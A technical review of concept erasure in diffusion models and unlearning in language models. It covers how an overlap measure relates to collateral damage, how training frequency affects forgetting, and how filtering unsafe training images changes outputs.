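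| Method | Direct prompts without the target (%) | Neighbour preservation (%) | Control preservation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| EDiff | 79.4 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 |
| SAeUron | 78.4 | 59.0 | 89.2 |
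| SLD | 99.6 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 98.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

(The published average for STEREO on direct prompts is 99.8, but its results on the five targets average 98.5.)

No method both removed the target from 90% of images and preserved 80% of its neighbours, though TRUST came closest. The methods mainly damaged neighbours, since all except STEREO preserved more than 85% of the unrelated controls.

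Some individual results are exceptions to the averages. On castle, SEOT removed the target from 98% of images and preserved 98% of its neighbours, while AdvUnlearn removed the target from 100% and preserved 83%. A newer method, in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), removed its target completely, and a classifier still recognised adjacent concepts in 77.76% of images. That figure is raw accuracy. Dividing it by the accuracy before erasure, as Wang and colleagues do, could raise it above 80%.

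Results from indirect prompts are harder to compare across concepts. Before any erasure, these prompts produced the target in 96% of images for cat but only 9.5% for castle, so a low rate for castle after erasure is weak evidence that the erasure worked.

### Does damage rise with κ?

The bound applies only to thorough erasure, so STEREO is the most relevant method. Wang and colleagues measured how well STEREO preserved neighbouring concepts and how far it moved those concepts' activations.

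| Target | κ | Neighbour preservation with STEREO (%) | Average movement of neighbours' activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 31.96 | 75.9 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.60 | 234.2 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.71 | 233.4 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.75 | 240.9 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.81 | 257.0 |

Preservation falls across the five targets in exactly the order κ predicts. A random ordering would match this with probability 1 in 120, and AdvUnlearn gives the same order.

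The sizes of the changes fit less well. Between castle and cat, κ nearly triples but preservation drops by only about 4 points. Between cat and dog, κ rises by only 0.12 but preservation drops by nearly 26 points. The activations for castle's neighbours moved a third as far as those for cat's neighbours, yet the model drew castle's neighbours hardly any better. How far an activation moves therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether the model can still draw the concept.

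Castle is also the only one of the five with a low κ, so Wang and colleagues added snake (0.37), fish (0.52), tree (0.63), butterfly (0.66) and car (0.83), and erased each with four methods. Across these added targets, average neighbour preservation fell steadily as κ rose, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%. Across all ten targets, the rank correlation between κ and neighbour preservation was about −0.81 for STEREO, −0.53 for SalUn, −0.33 for EDiff and −0.15 for ESD. The relationship looks real for the most aggressive method and weak or absent for gentler ones.

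ESD and EDiff are less relevant as tests because they often failed to remove the target. ESD removed trees from only 40% of images and EDiff from 32%.

The evidence that κ affects whether the target disappears is much weaker. Over the ten targets, the rank correlation between κ and ESD's success on direct prompts is only about −0.4. Trees (0.63) were the hardest to remove, while bears (0.82) were among the easiest. This fits *TILDE*'s results for celebrities and characters, which were easy to remove, but removing them greatly harmed related concepts.

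### Is L really constant?

Wang and colleagues also test the formula itself. They can't observe $L$ directly at the point where a method has erased the target, so they solve for it, using the movement they measured:

$$L = \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{\text{movement of neighbours}}$$

This is where the 0.0034 in the example came from. Because $L$ is fitted to the same data, the match between the minimum of 253 for dog and the observed 257 is not independent evidence. A better test is whether every target gives the same $L$. With STEREO, the five values run from 0.0032 to 0.0035, a spread of 7.8%, compared with spreads of 24% to 57% for the other four methods tested. Wang and colleagues conclude that STEREO operates close to the theoretical limit.

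This conclusion has two problems. First, they measured movement in a late layer of the U-Net but took κ from the middle layer, whereas the theorem requires both to come from the same layer. Second, $L$ is no longer constant when calculated with the κ values they report for the late layer, which are 0.39 for castle, 0.36 for cat, 0.61 for horse, 0.91 for bear and 0.76 for dog. With these values, $L$ ranges from about 0.0015 for cat to 0.0050 for castle.

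AdvUnlearn's result on cat is also a problem. The method removed the target from every image, with both direct and indirect prompts, while moving the neighbours' activations by 110.5 on average. With $L$ at 0.0034, the minimum would be about 226. Either $L$ is at least twice as large, in which case STEREO is far from the limit, or $L$ differs between methods and we can learn little about the model from it.

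A separate estimate of $L$, based on how much small changes to prompts affect the images, gave 0.174. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two estimates to probabilities that stop changing near 0 and 1. The estimates also use different layers, and only the larger one averages activations before measuring distance, so they may not be comparable.

### Newer models

On SDXL, Wang and colleagues tested only ESD, on three targets. Neighbour preservation again fell as κ rose, from 90.9% for cat (κ = 0.65) to 85.0% for castle (0.72) and 77.1% for dog (0.92). Three targets would fall in this order by chance one time in six.

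Castle's κ had been 0.27 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a low κ is not a fixed property of the concept. κ also varies within one model. On version 1.4, castle's κ is 0.77 when measured at step 10 instead of step 25, about the same as for cat, horse and bear. Cat and castle also passed both thresholds on SDXL, with the target gone from 99% and 91% of images respectively. On version 1.4, no target with a κ of 0.52 or more passed both with any of the methods that have published results for each target.

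FLUX has no cross-attention layer like the one used to measure overlap. A substitute measure gave values near 1 for everything, including 0.99 for an airplane and a teapot, so it can't be used to test the theory. ESD still did heavy damage on FLUX, preserving only 36% of dog's neighbours and 38% of cat's. Castle had hardly any advantage, at 41%. At least 95% of the unrelated controls survived.

Overlap in the text encoder doesn't explain the pattern well either. Wang and colleagues applied their estimator to T5, one of the two text encoders in FLUX, and found a κ of zero for all five targets. In a separate comparison of ten concepts on SDXL, nine had a κ of 1 in CLIP's text space, but only horse, dog and car had any measurable overlap in the image network. Part of the damage on FLUX could still come from its CLIP encoder, which they didn't test.

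### Neighbours that are also the target

All five neighbours of the concept "dog" are themselves dogs. A model that never generates a dog, whatever the prompt, can't generate a labrador. STEREO's 1.81% on "dog" may therefore be close to the result a developer would want if the aim were to prevent the model from generating any dogs.

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) count "puppy" and "beagle" as versions of "dog" that should be erased with it, and grizzlies and polar bears as versions of "bear". If erasing "dog" also removes beagles, their benchmark counts that as a success, whereas Wang and colleagues' tests count it as collateral damage.

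This also affects κ. Without mares, ponies, stallions and foals, horse's remaining overlap would come from donkeys, zebras and mules. Donkeys alone cover 41% of horse's activations, so κ would be between 0.41 and 0.81. But subtypes don't always produce a high κ. All seven of snake's neighbours are snakes, and its κ is only 0.37.

Cat is a fairer test because four of its five neighbours (lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah) are different animals. STEREO preserved only 28% of them on average, so the trade-off is not just a matter of definitions.

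The classifier can also introduce errors. If the model draws a beagle when asked for a dog, the classifier may label the image "beagle" and count "dog" as erased. Wang and colleagues checked the classifier by testing whether it could distinguish dogs, cats, bears, horses and castles from each other, which is much easier than distinguishing a dog from a labrador.

### Gaps in the proof

Step 4 of the derivation replaces one fraction with another. κ is a share of the target's region, but the average in the theorem runs over prompts for every other concept. Wang and colleagues' vocabulary has 64 concepts besides dog, and ten of these are its possible neighbours. Even if every prompt for those ten landed in dog's region, they would make up only 16% of the prompts, well below the κ of 0.89. Wang and colleagues state the replacement as an assumption, but it fails with a realistic range of concepts.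 A weaker result could still hold for the average over close neighbours, which are what the experiments measure.

The assumption that every target activation must move is also questionable. It concerns only one layer, and a method could leave that layer unchanged but remove the target later in the network. A filter that blocks finished pictures would move no activations. SEOT is a likely counterexample from the experiments. It removed castles from 98% of images, but Wang and colleagues left it out of the late-layer movement measurements because its effect there was too small to detect.

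Wang and colleagues explain that SAeUron has little effect on most neighbouring concepts because it moves activations only slightly, but their own measurements show movements about ten times larger than those from fine-tuning.

The proof also makes two smaller assumptions that are doubtful. The first is that a prompt in the target's region always produced the target before the edit, which is clearly untrue of indirect prompts. The second is that an edit moves two prompts' activations by similar amounts if they start close together, but an edit tied to the word "horse" might move the activations for a horse prompt and not those for a donkey prompt.

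So the formula is better read as a plausible model of the trade-off than as a proven limit. The tests cover only objects, and nobody has checked whether κ explains anything about faces, artists' styles or violence.

### Other evidence that damage follows similarity

Independent evidence supports the broader claim that erasure hurts similar concepts most. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) chose 25 concepts in five groups (dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment). They erased one concept at a time and generated 500 images of every concept after each erasure. Erasing "English springer" made the model clearly worse at generating other dogs and left most of the other groups unchanged. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity also had little effect on most of the 25 concepts, though none of these is closely similar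 to anything in the set.

In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) erased the style "Abstractionism" from a model trained on photo-editor styles. Other styles tended to survive less well the closer their text embeddings were to the target's, and the correlation was strong. The keys and values of these closer styles also changed more, as in UCE's formula.

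They then tried to prevent the damage. A language model listed related concepts, and the method removed the part of each training update that would affect those concepts' embeddings. If $g$ is the original update and $P$ projects onto the space spanned by the related embeddings, the new update is

$$g' = (I - P)\,g$$

The keys and values of the listed concepts then stay the same, to a first approximation, while those of the target can still change as long as its embedding isn't just a combination of the listed concepts' embeddings. Over a sequence of twelve erasures, this preserved related concepts better than any of the other remedies tested alone. Because reducing the interference reduced the damage, this is stronger evidence than the correlation, which rests on one target style. It also suggests that some damage to neighbours is avoidable.

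Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge*, had Llama models name concepts near a target and rank them by similarity to it. They then compared 30 images of each concept generated before the target was erased with 30 generated after. When the target was "Formula 1 car", concepts ranked as more similar changed more, whichever erasure method and language model they used. Rankings from larger language models correlated more strongly with the amount of change.

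But each language model chose its own ten neighbours, so the stronger correlations may partly reflect differences between the lists. The smallest model's list included "racing motorcycle", while the largest model's included particular cars such as the Chaparral 2J. The subtype problem also affects these lists, since the nearest concept to "Van Gogh style" on two of them was *The Starry Night*, which Van Gogh painted.

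### Looks or meaning?

EraseBench, a benchmark by Amara and colleagues, covers more than 100 concepts and separates those that look alike from those that are only associated with each other. Its non-targets include concepts that look like the target (a tiger when the target is "cat"), painters with a similar style, and concepts often paired with the target, as in sun and moon or lock and key. The table gives accuracy on these related concepts after erasure as a percentage of the unedited model's accuracy.

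| Method | Similar-looking objects | Similar artists | Familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 97 | 88 | 97 |
| ESD | 78 | 58 | 80 |
| MACE | 78 | 71 | 80 |
| AdvUnlearn | 76 | 40 | 73 |
| Receler | 77 | 33 | 65 |

Familiar pairs did about as well as look-alikes, which suggests that visual similarity is not all that matters. When Receler erased "lock", recognition of keys fell from 98% to 30%. Captions often mention locks and keys together, which may link them in the model. However, a few of the familiar pairs, such as pen and pencil, also look alike. Every method did the most damage to similar artists. By contrast, a hot air balloon and a house were still recognisable every time after "cat", "goat" or "seal" was erased.

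The results for cups suggest the opposite. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* reports that erasing "cup" cut recognition of wine glasses from over 90% to under 50% with every method. In EraseBench, erasing "cup" lowered recognition of saucers only from 87% to between 68% and 80%. Saucers are used with cups, but wine glasses are more similar to cups in shape and use. The studies used different prompts and classifiers, so this comparison is only suggestive.

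Which neighbouring concept is damaged can also depend on the erasure method. After UCE erased "goat", recognition of sheep fell from 99% to 37%, while recognition of ibex barely changed. AdvUnlearn kept sheep at 95% but cut ibex from 46% to 14%, so no single ranking of neighbours by similarity can predict both results.

Accuracy also doesn't measure some of the harm. Amara and colleagues found more distortions in pictures of related concepts even when the right animal still appeared, and people who compared pairs of images generally preferred the one from the unedited model.

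When "cat" was erased, adding tigers, panthers and other similar animals to the list of concepts to preserve improved the pictures of those animals, but cats gradually reappeared. The evidence is a set of example pictures rather than a count.

A concept can be vulnerable even if it doesn't resemble the target. In Bui and colleagues' experiment, "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small structure that holds a church bell) got worse whatever the target was, even a dog. The unedited model drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most of the others, so a small disturbance may have been enough to spoil them. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two fragile concepts were "bell cote" and "projector".

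Erasing one concept could also damage another much more than the reverse. A symmetric score, such as the similarity between two text embeddings, can't explain this asymmetry. κ allows for it, because a small region can lie almost entirely inside a large one. But κ describes only the target, so it can't be used to identify a neighbour that the model could barely draw before the erasure.

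## Frequency: how often a concept appeared in training

Overlap seems to affect the damage an erasure does more than whether the target disappears. How often a concept appeared in the training data may also explain how hard it is to erase. This explanation has decent experimental support, but nearly all of it comes from language models.

### Count, share and memorisation

Frequency can be a count or a share. The count is the number of training examples that contain the concept, and the share is that number divided by the size of the dataset. If a developer doubles a dataset without adding any examples of horses, the count for horses stays the same and the share halves.

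Memorisation is about one particular example. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measure it by comparing models trained with and without that example. For a picture $x_i$ with the correct label $y_i$, the score is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[f_{\text{with } i}(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[f_{\text{without } i}(x_i) = y_i]$$

If models label an unusual photo correctly 95% of the time when it was in their training data and 20% of the time when it wasn't, the photo scores 0.75, the difference between the two rates. An ordinary photo of a cat scores close to zero because models can learn to label it from other cat photos.

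When a concept appears often in training, each example of it therefore tends to have a low memorisation score. Even a picture that appears a thousand times in the data would score near zero, because removing one copy would barely change the model.

### Why frequent knowledge might be harder to remove

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) propose in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* that a model's "belief" in facts that appear often in training is stronger, which makes those facts harder to unlearn. Presumably each repetition moves the weights further toward the same answer, so unlearning has to reverse a larger change.

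They don't measure the strength of this belief. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer. It slightly changes a model's parameters and records how much the model's predictions on an example change. Examples whose predictions barely change are harder to unlearn. If frequent facts are also more stable in this way, that would support the proposed mechanism.

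### Ten thousand invented biographies

Krishnan and colleagues first tested the idea on invented people, so they could set the counts themselves. A program gave each person a birthday, a university, an employer and a few other attributes. It then wrote 10,000 short biographies and 60,000 questions with answers.

The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 20 million to 210 million parameters from scratch. The training data included biographies of everyone, but questions about only half of the people. About a sixth of the people had ten times as many biographies as everyone else. Another sixth, with the normal number, served as the comparison group. By the end of training, the models scored about 80% on unseen questions about either group.

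The team then unlearned one attribute for one group at a time, training only on the questions. The loss had two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The second part preserves answers about other people. The researchers tried three versions of the first part:

- gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the correct answer
- SimNPO, which does the same but pushes less as the answer becomes improbable
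- refusal training, which teaches the model to reply "I don't know"

Using gradient ascent to remove employers from the smallest model reduced question answering to below 20% for both groups. But when the model continued a biography from its beginning, recall was about 20 percentage points higher for the frequent group. Testing with questions alone would have missed the effect of frequency.

Unlearning also harmed knowledge about people outside the target group. Performance fell by 25% on answering questions about them, but by only 10% on completing their biographies. Results were similar for other attributes. SimNPO also left more of the frequent group's biographies intact.

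Refusal training was the exception, as frequency made no visible difference there. Biography completion stayed at 98% or higher for both groups. Krishnan and colleagues think the model memorised "I don't know", a phrase that never appeared in its training data, as the reply to these questions. The model kept the facts and only learned not to state them in answers, much as some image methods block a concept's name without removing the model's ability to draw it.

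The effect of frequency appeared at every model size. Larger models also kept more of the biographies while still failing the questions, which suggests that question-based tests become more misleading as models grow. However, even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of biographies from the effect of their share of the total. The frequent group supplied about two thirds of all the biographies in the training data, and the comparison group supplied 7%.

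It also mixes repetition with variety in wording, because the frequent group's extra biographies used newly sampled sentence templates. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) argues that the way training data encodes a fact may strongly affect how hard the fact is to unlearn. Repeating the same biographies word for word would show how much of the 20-point gap comes from repetition alone.

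### Real facts and their counts

For a more realistic test, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B, a language model whose training text, Dolma, is public. They collected questions about capitals, book authors and miscellaneous facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they counted how often its two parts, such as "China" and "Beijing", appeared within 200 word-pieces of each other in Dolma.

They sorted each set by count and split it into three equal groups. Then they unlearned up to 100 facts from either the rare or the frequent group, with the middle group as the facts to preserve. These are the median counts:

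| Facts | Rare | Middle | Frequent | Frequent ÷ rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 202,202 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Book authors | 124 | 7,436 | 21,362 | 172 |
| Wikipedia facts | 226 | 1,940 | 185,913 | 823 |

Unlearning removed rare facts more thoroughly than common ones in all three sets. Results were compared at the same loss of general ability, so that a method couldn't look effective merely by damaging the model. The tests used reworded questions and prompts to judge whether a given answer was true or false.

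Performance on reworded questions usually fell less for frequent facts than for less frequent ones. When it did fall for frequent facts, the true-or-false score stayed above 99%. For example, a model might no longer name Beijing as China's capital but still mark that answer as true.

"Rare" is relative to the type of fact. Aruba and its capital, Oranjestad, were in the rare group for capitals even though they appeared together 44,341 times, about twice the median for the frequent group of book authors. The test therefore doesn't show how many mentions make a fact hard to remove.

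The counts are also imperfect. "China" and "Beijing" can appear close together in text that isn't about capitals. *Othello* landed in the rare group with 128 mentions because the researchers searched for its full title, although the model had surely seen Shakespeare credited with "Othello" far more often. Random errors like these would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so they probably don't explain the result. A bigger concern is that China has many more connections to other knowledge than Aruba does.

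### Popular people and well-connected facts

Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, also found that popular entities were harder to erase from larger models than from smaller ones, and that trying to erase them often removed related knowledge too. Rare facts were much easier to remove without side effects.

*Anatomy of Unlearning* (2026), a related benchmark from the same team, measured popularity by Wikipedia links and by a language model's rating of each fact's prominence. These measures probably track only roughly how often a fact appeared in training.

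That benchmark also shows that how well a model unlearns a fact depends on when it learned it. Borisiuk and colleagues got smoother forgetting and 10–50% higher retention when they first fine-tuned the model on the facts to be removed, while unlearning directly from the pretrained model was unstable. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, similarly reports that fine-tuned knowledge collapses much faster than pretrained knowledge. Tests that add invented facts to a finished model may therefore make unlearning look easier than it is. The biography experiment largely avoids this problem because its models learned about the people from the start.

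The effect of frequency is less clear when models are tested with indirect questions. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) describes a person without naming them and asks the model to choose another fact about the same person. Maharjan and Liu ranked people by Wikipedia page views, references and article length, then used NPO, a close relative of SimNPO, to make the model unlearn some of them. For popular people, the person's name still appeared in the model's written reasoning in over 74% of cases. For little-known people, the name never appeared, but the model still chose the right fact 60–90% of the time. A search for the person's name would miss this remaining knowledge.

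Popularity may even make some knowledge easier to remove. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) mapped which characters appear together in the Harry Potter books and which US senators appear together on Wikipedia. They scored each prompt by how many well-connected names it mentioned, then tested two unlearning methods on four language models. One method, WHP, retrains the model to give generic answers, and the other combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs.

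Before unlearning, the models recalled facts more often when the prompt had a higher score, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After WHP the correlations were still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33, but after gradient ascent they were negative, at −0.14 to −0.25. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many other facts in the set to be unlearned. If so, gradient ascent would update those parameters repeatedly.

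This is plausible, but some of the paper's results point the other way. Prompts written as if from an authority, such as a Hogwarts records official, had the highest average scores. After gradient ascent, all four models recalled more on these prompts than on plain questions, for both subjects. For the smallest model, recall of Harry Potter facts was 20.7% with the authority prompts and 4.3% with plain ones. The score also rises when a prompt names more people or things, which may simply give the model more hints.

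### Memorised and overlapping pictures

Zhao and colleagues' work predates these studies and concerns image classifiers, which label pictures instead of drawing them. They removed sets of 3,000 training pictures and compared the result with a model retrained without those pictures. Their score is

$$\text{ToW} = (1-\Delta_F)(1-\Delta_R)(1-\Delta_T)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the gap in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models, measured on the removed pictures ($F$), the remaining training pictures ($R$) or new test pictures ($T$). Gaps of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 give a score of about 0.81, and a perfect match gives 1.

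With most methods, highly memorised pictures were harder to unlearn. But the two methods that train the model on wrong labels, SalUn and Random-label, did better on highly memorised pictures and poorly on those with low memorisation scores.

A model retrained without one ordinary cat image still labels that image correctly, because it learned from all the other cats. Matching the retrained model therefore requires almost no change, so leaving the original model alone scores well, while forcing a wrong label changes it too much. In one test on a mixed set, researchers left the least memorised third alone, used ordinary fine-tuning on the middle third and applied SalUn to the most memorised third. This scored 0.965, compared with 0.849 for the best single method applied to the whole set.

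This result need not contradict the finding that frequent facts are harder to remove, because the two experiments have different goals. Zhao and colleagues want to remove the influence of particular pictures, and each picture of a common kind has little influence. Krishnan and colleagues want to make the fact itself unavailable, even though much of the training text supports it. Concept erasure usually has the second goal.

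For privacy, the first goal matters more, and rare examples may be the risky ones. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) gives the example of emails containing phone numbers with uncommon area codes. Tests that average over random examples would seldom include such emails. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) suggests that atypical examples are harder to unlearn because models usually learn them late, after more updates.

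Zhao and colleagues also tested overlap, using a different measure from κ. Their score divides the spread within the removed and remaining sets by the distance between the sets:

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\text{Var}(R) + \text{Var}(F)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_R-\mu)^2 + (\mu_F-\mu)^2\right]}$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$ are the average internal representations of the two sets, and $\mu$ is the average over all the training pictures. A high score means the sets are hard to tell apart. Every method did worse as the score rose, especially the two relabelling methods. If a model is trained to mislabel one picture, it will probably also mislabel similar pictures that it was supposed to keep.

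The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of overlap, because the researchers varied overlap by choosing different pictures. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) points out that studies like this one hold the model fixed, so they can't separate the effect of overlap inside the model from other factors. A better test would vary only that overlap and keep the data and the unlearning method the same.

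### No direct test on image generators

No published study appears to have compared a concept's frequency in an image generator's training captions with its residual rate or recoverability after erasure. The frequency data exist for Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023) counts every word and pair of adjacent words in LAION's captions.

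*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) comes closest to a direct test. It counts the training images of celebrities and artists' styles to find an "imitation threshold", the smallest number from which a model can produce a recognisable likeness. The threshold measures how many images a model needs to learn a concept, but it doesn't show whether a face seen 90,000 times is harder to erase than one seen 3,000 times.

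*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) explains that caption counts measure how often people mention something, which may differ from how often it appears in the images. Nudity, for example, may be visible in many images whose captions don't mention it.

Fuchi and Takagi offer some indirect evidence. They attributed the slow erasure of bananas to their frequency in the training data and noted that SPM also struggled to erase them, but they did not measure that frequency.

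A later benchmark, *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025), tested eleven methods on 18 concepts. Many did poorly on cats, dogs or frogs, but none did poorly on tench (a fish), gas pumps or golf balls.

Their score for direct prompts compares captions of the images generated before and after erasure, and is zero if the target still appears. The score for indirect prompts compares the images themselves. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. These are averages over the eleven methods:

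| | Direct prompts | Indirect prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Styles | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Characters | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Celebrities | 0.96 | 0.60 |

Cats and dogs are surely more common in captions than tench or gas pumps, so the results for objects fit the frequency hypothesis. The other rows are harder to reconcile with it. The celebrities were Donald Trump, Shinzo Abe, Emma Watson and Angela Merkel, all of whom must appear in a great many captions, yet direct prompts rarely produced any of them after erasure. Some methods failed on certain indirect prompts for Trump, perhaps because of his fame, but one person is too small a sample to tell.

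### What else comes with frequency

Frequent concepts tend to have more neighbours, more subtypes and more ways to describe them. The earlier finding that "dog" is harder to suppress than "corgi" could therefore be due to breadth, overlap or frequency. The same experiment found that pigs were easy to erase, which is also hard to explain by frequency alone, since "pig" is not a rare word.

Whether a word is a proper or common noun may also matter. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) measured how gradient ascent changed the predictions of Mistral-7B, a language model. The model's loss rose by an average of 0.037 for proper nouns and 0.016 for common nouns. This is consistent with celebrities and characters being easy to erase, but the statistical evidence is fairly weak ($p = 0.042$). Common nouns are also usually more frequent and broader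 than names, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause.

Celebrities are the clearest evidence against the idea that frequency alone makes a concept hard to erase, because they can appear in many captions and still be easier to erase than their frequency would suggest. This may be because captions refer to a celebrity in only a few ways, so an edit to one name probably affects most of the captions that mention them.

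Alternatively, frequency may affect recoverability more than it affects the residual rate. In the biography experiment, direct questions failed about equally often for people who appeared frequently in the training data and people who appeared rarely, and the difference appeared only when the model continued a biography. An image model might likewise stop producing a very famous face from direct prompts, yet take less effort to recover that face than an obscure one. Comparing celebrities would be a good test, because breadth would stay roughly constant while the counts varied from a few hundred images to tens of thousands.

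## Concepts that return from their parts even when left out of training

A model can generate some concepts that never appeared in its training data by combining others it learned. How hard a concept is to remove therefore depends on more than how often it appeared in training.

A compositional concept is one that a model can produce by combining other concepts it still has. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, write such a combination as

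$$m = c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \dots \wedge c_k$$

where each $c_i$ is a concept that the model can draw and that may be harmless alone. Children, drinking and wine together make a picture of underage drinking. A model that has unlearned "Superman" may likewise still draw someone very like him from a man, blue tights and a red cape.

A concept can be compositional without being broad. Superman is narrow, since few descriptions fit him, but a model could assemble him from parts. "Dog" is fairly broad, but a model that had never seen a dog would probably struggle to build one. Violence is both broad and compositional, and an actor's face is neither. Covering more descriptions of the target helps less with a compositional concept than with a broad one, because the model is supposed to keep the compositional concept's parts.

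Nie and colleagues tested this on ten themes, such as underage driving, with 100 combinations for each. They erased one combination and then prompted for the other 99. Five existing methods, including ESD and UCE, left more inappropriate images than the team's own method, which uses a language model to list other combinations with the same theme.

As in *UNLEARNCANVAS*, using existing methods to erase a combination of an object and a style also damaged the model's ability to draw each separately. After erasure with ESD, the model drew the same object correctly in other styles only 47.5% of the time, down from 98.8%. The new method kept this at 93.7%. It trains the model to avoid the combination while preserving each part, and applies this training only to the early denoising steps. Applying the same training to the last quarter of denoising barely weakened the combination, which suggests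 that the model combines the parts early.

### Leaving a concept out of the training data

When a concept reappears after erasure, the model may have kept some of what it learned about the concept or rebuilt it from its parts. Removing pictures of the concept before training is a stronger test of whether the model can build it from parts, because it rules out leftover knowledge.

Researchers often call this retraining the "gold standard" of unlearning. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that it guarantees less than the name suggests. A developer can delete the examples they find, but the model still generalises from the rest. Deleting every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man still leaves photos of people in Spider-Man Halloween costumes. Also deleting images of comic books, spiders, the human form and anything red or blue might work,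 but it would ruin the model for many other uses.

The main example is CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The model draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked, although its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him. The data do include personal photographs in which Mickey appears, some of them from Disney World. The example therefore shows how hard it is to exclude a famous character completely, but not that a model could build Mickey from unrelated parts.

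Stable Diffusion 2 was an early public trial of filtering. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the company's adult-content filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users then had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks the company loosened the filter, fine-tuned the model on the newly filtered data, and released it as version 2.1. Filtering, like erasure, can evidently harm concepts it doesn't target.

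Version 2 also got worse at drawing celebrities and imitating artists. According to Fortune (2022), the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, attributed only the loss of explicit content to cleaning the data. He attributed the other losses to the way the tool encodes data, and the model did have a new text encoder. If Mostaque was right, the model lost explicit content because the company removed pictures, but a change in how it processed text was enough to make it lose many names.

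Too much changed between versions to measure the filter's effect. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) concludes that filtering training data offers limited protection for closed models and none for models whose weights are public.

### Training on 0% to 9.6% unsafe images

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran a controlled version of this experiment by training the same model several times and changing only the training data. The model, PRX, has 1.2 billion parameters and uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The data were nearly eight million pictures made by other image generators. A classifier called LlavaGuard labelled 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe in one of nine categories. To raise the unsafe share above 1.2% while keeping the dataset at full size, the team duplicated unsafe pictures.

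Each model then generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from ordinary prompts and 9,000 from prompts the paper calls adversarial (1,000 per category). Many of the adversarial prompts came from sites such as Civitai, where people share what they generate. They are not the optimised strings used in attacks such as UnlearnDiffAtk. LlavaGuard classified the images, and three other classifiers checked the results.

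| Training images | Unsafe images | Unsafe share (%) | Unsafe outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0 | 16.6 |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2 | 20.6 |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5.0 | 25.5 |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6 | 26.4 |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2 | 21.5 |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 | 23.5 |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6 | 26.2 |

The smaller datasets make it possible to separate the effect of the share of unsafe pictures from the effect of their number, which the biography experiment with language models could not do. Putting the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a dataset of one million instead of eight million raised unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 26.2%. Cutting their number to an eighth while keeping their share at 1.2% changed the result by less than a percentage point, which could easily be chance. The model trained on only 100,000 pictures was worse, perhaps because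 its training data had too little variety.

However, a larger share of unsafe pictures also means that the model sees more of them during training. Every run showed the model 25.6 million pictures, counting repeats, whatever the size of the dataset. At a share of 1.2%, about 310,000 of those were unsafe, whether the dataset held 12,000 different unsafe pictures or 96,000. To separate the effect of share from that of exposure, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model on a 0.6% share for twice as long. This doubled the number of unsafe pictures it saw, but its unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

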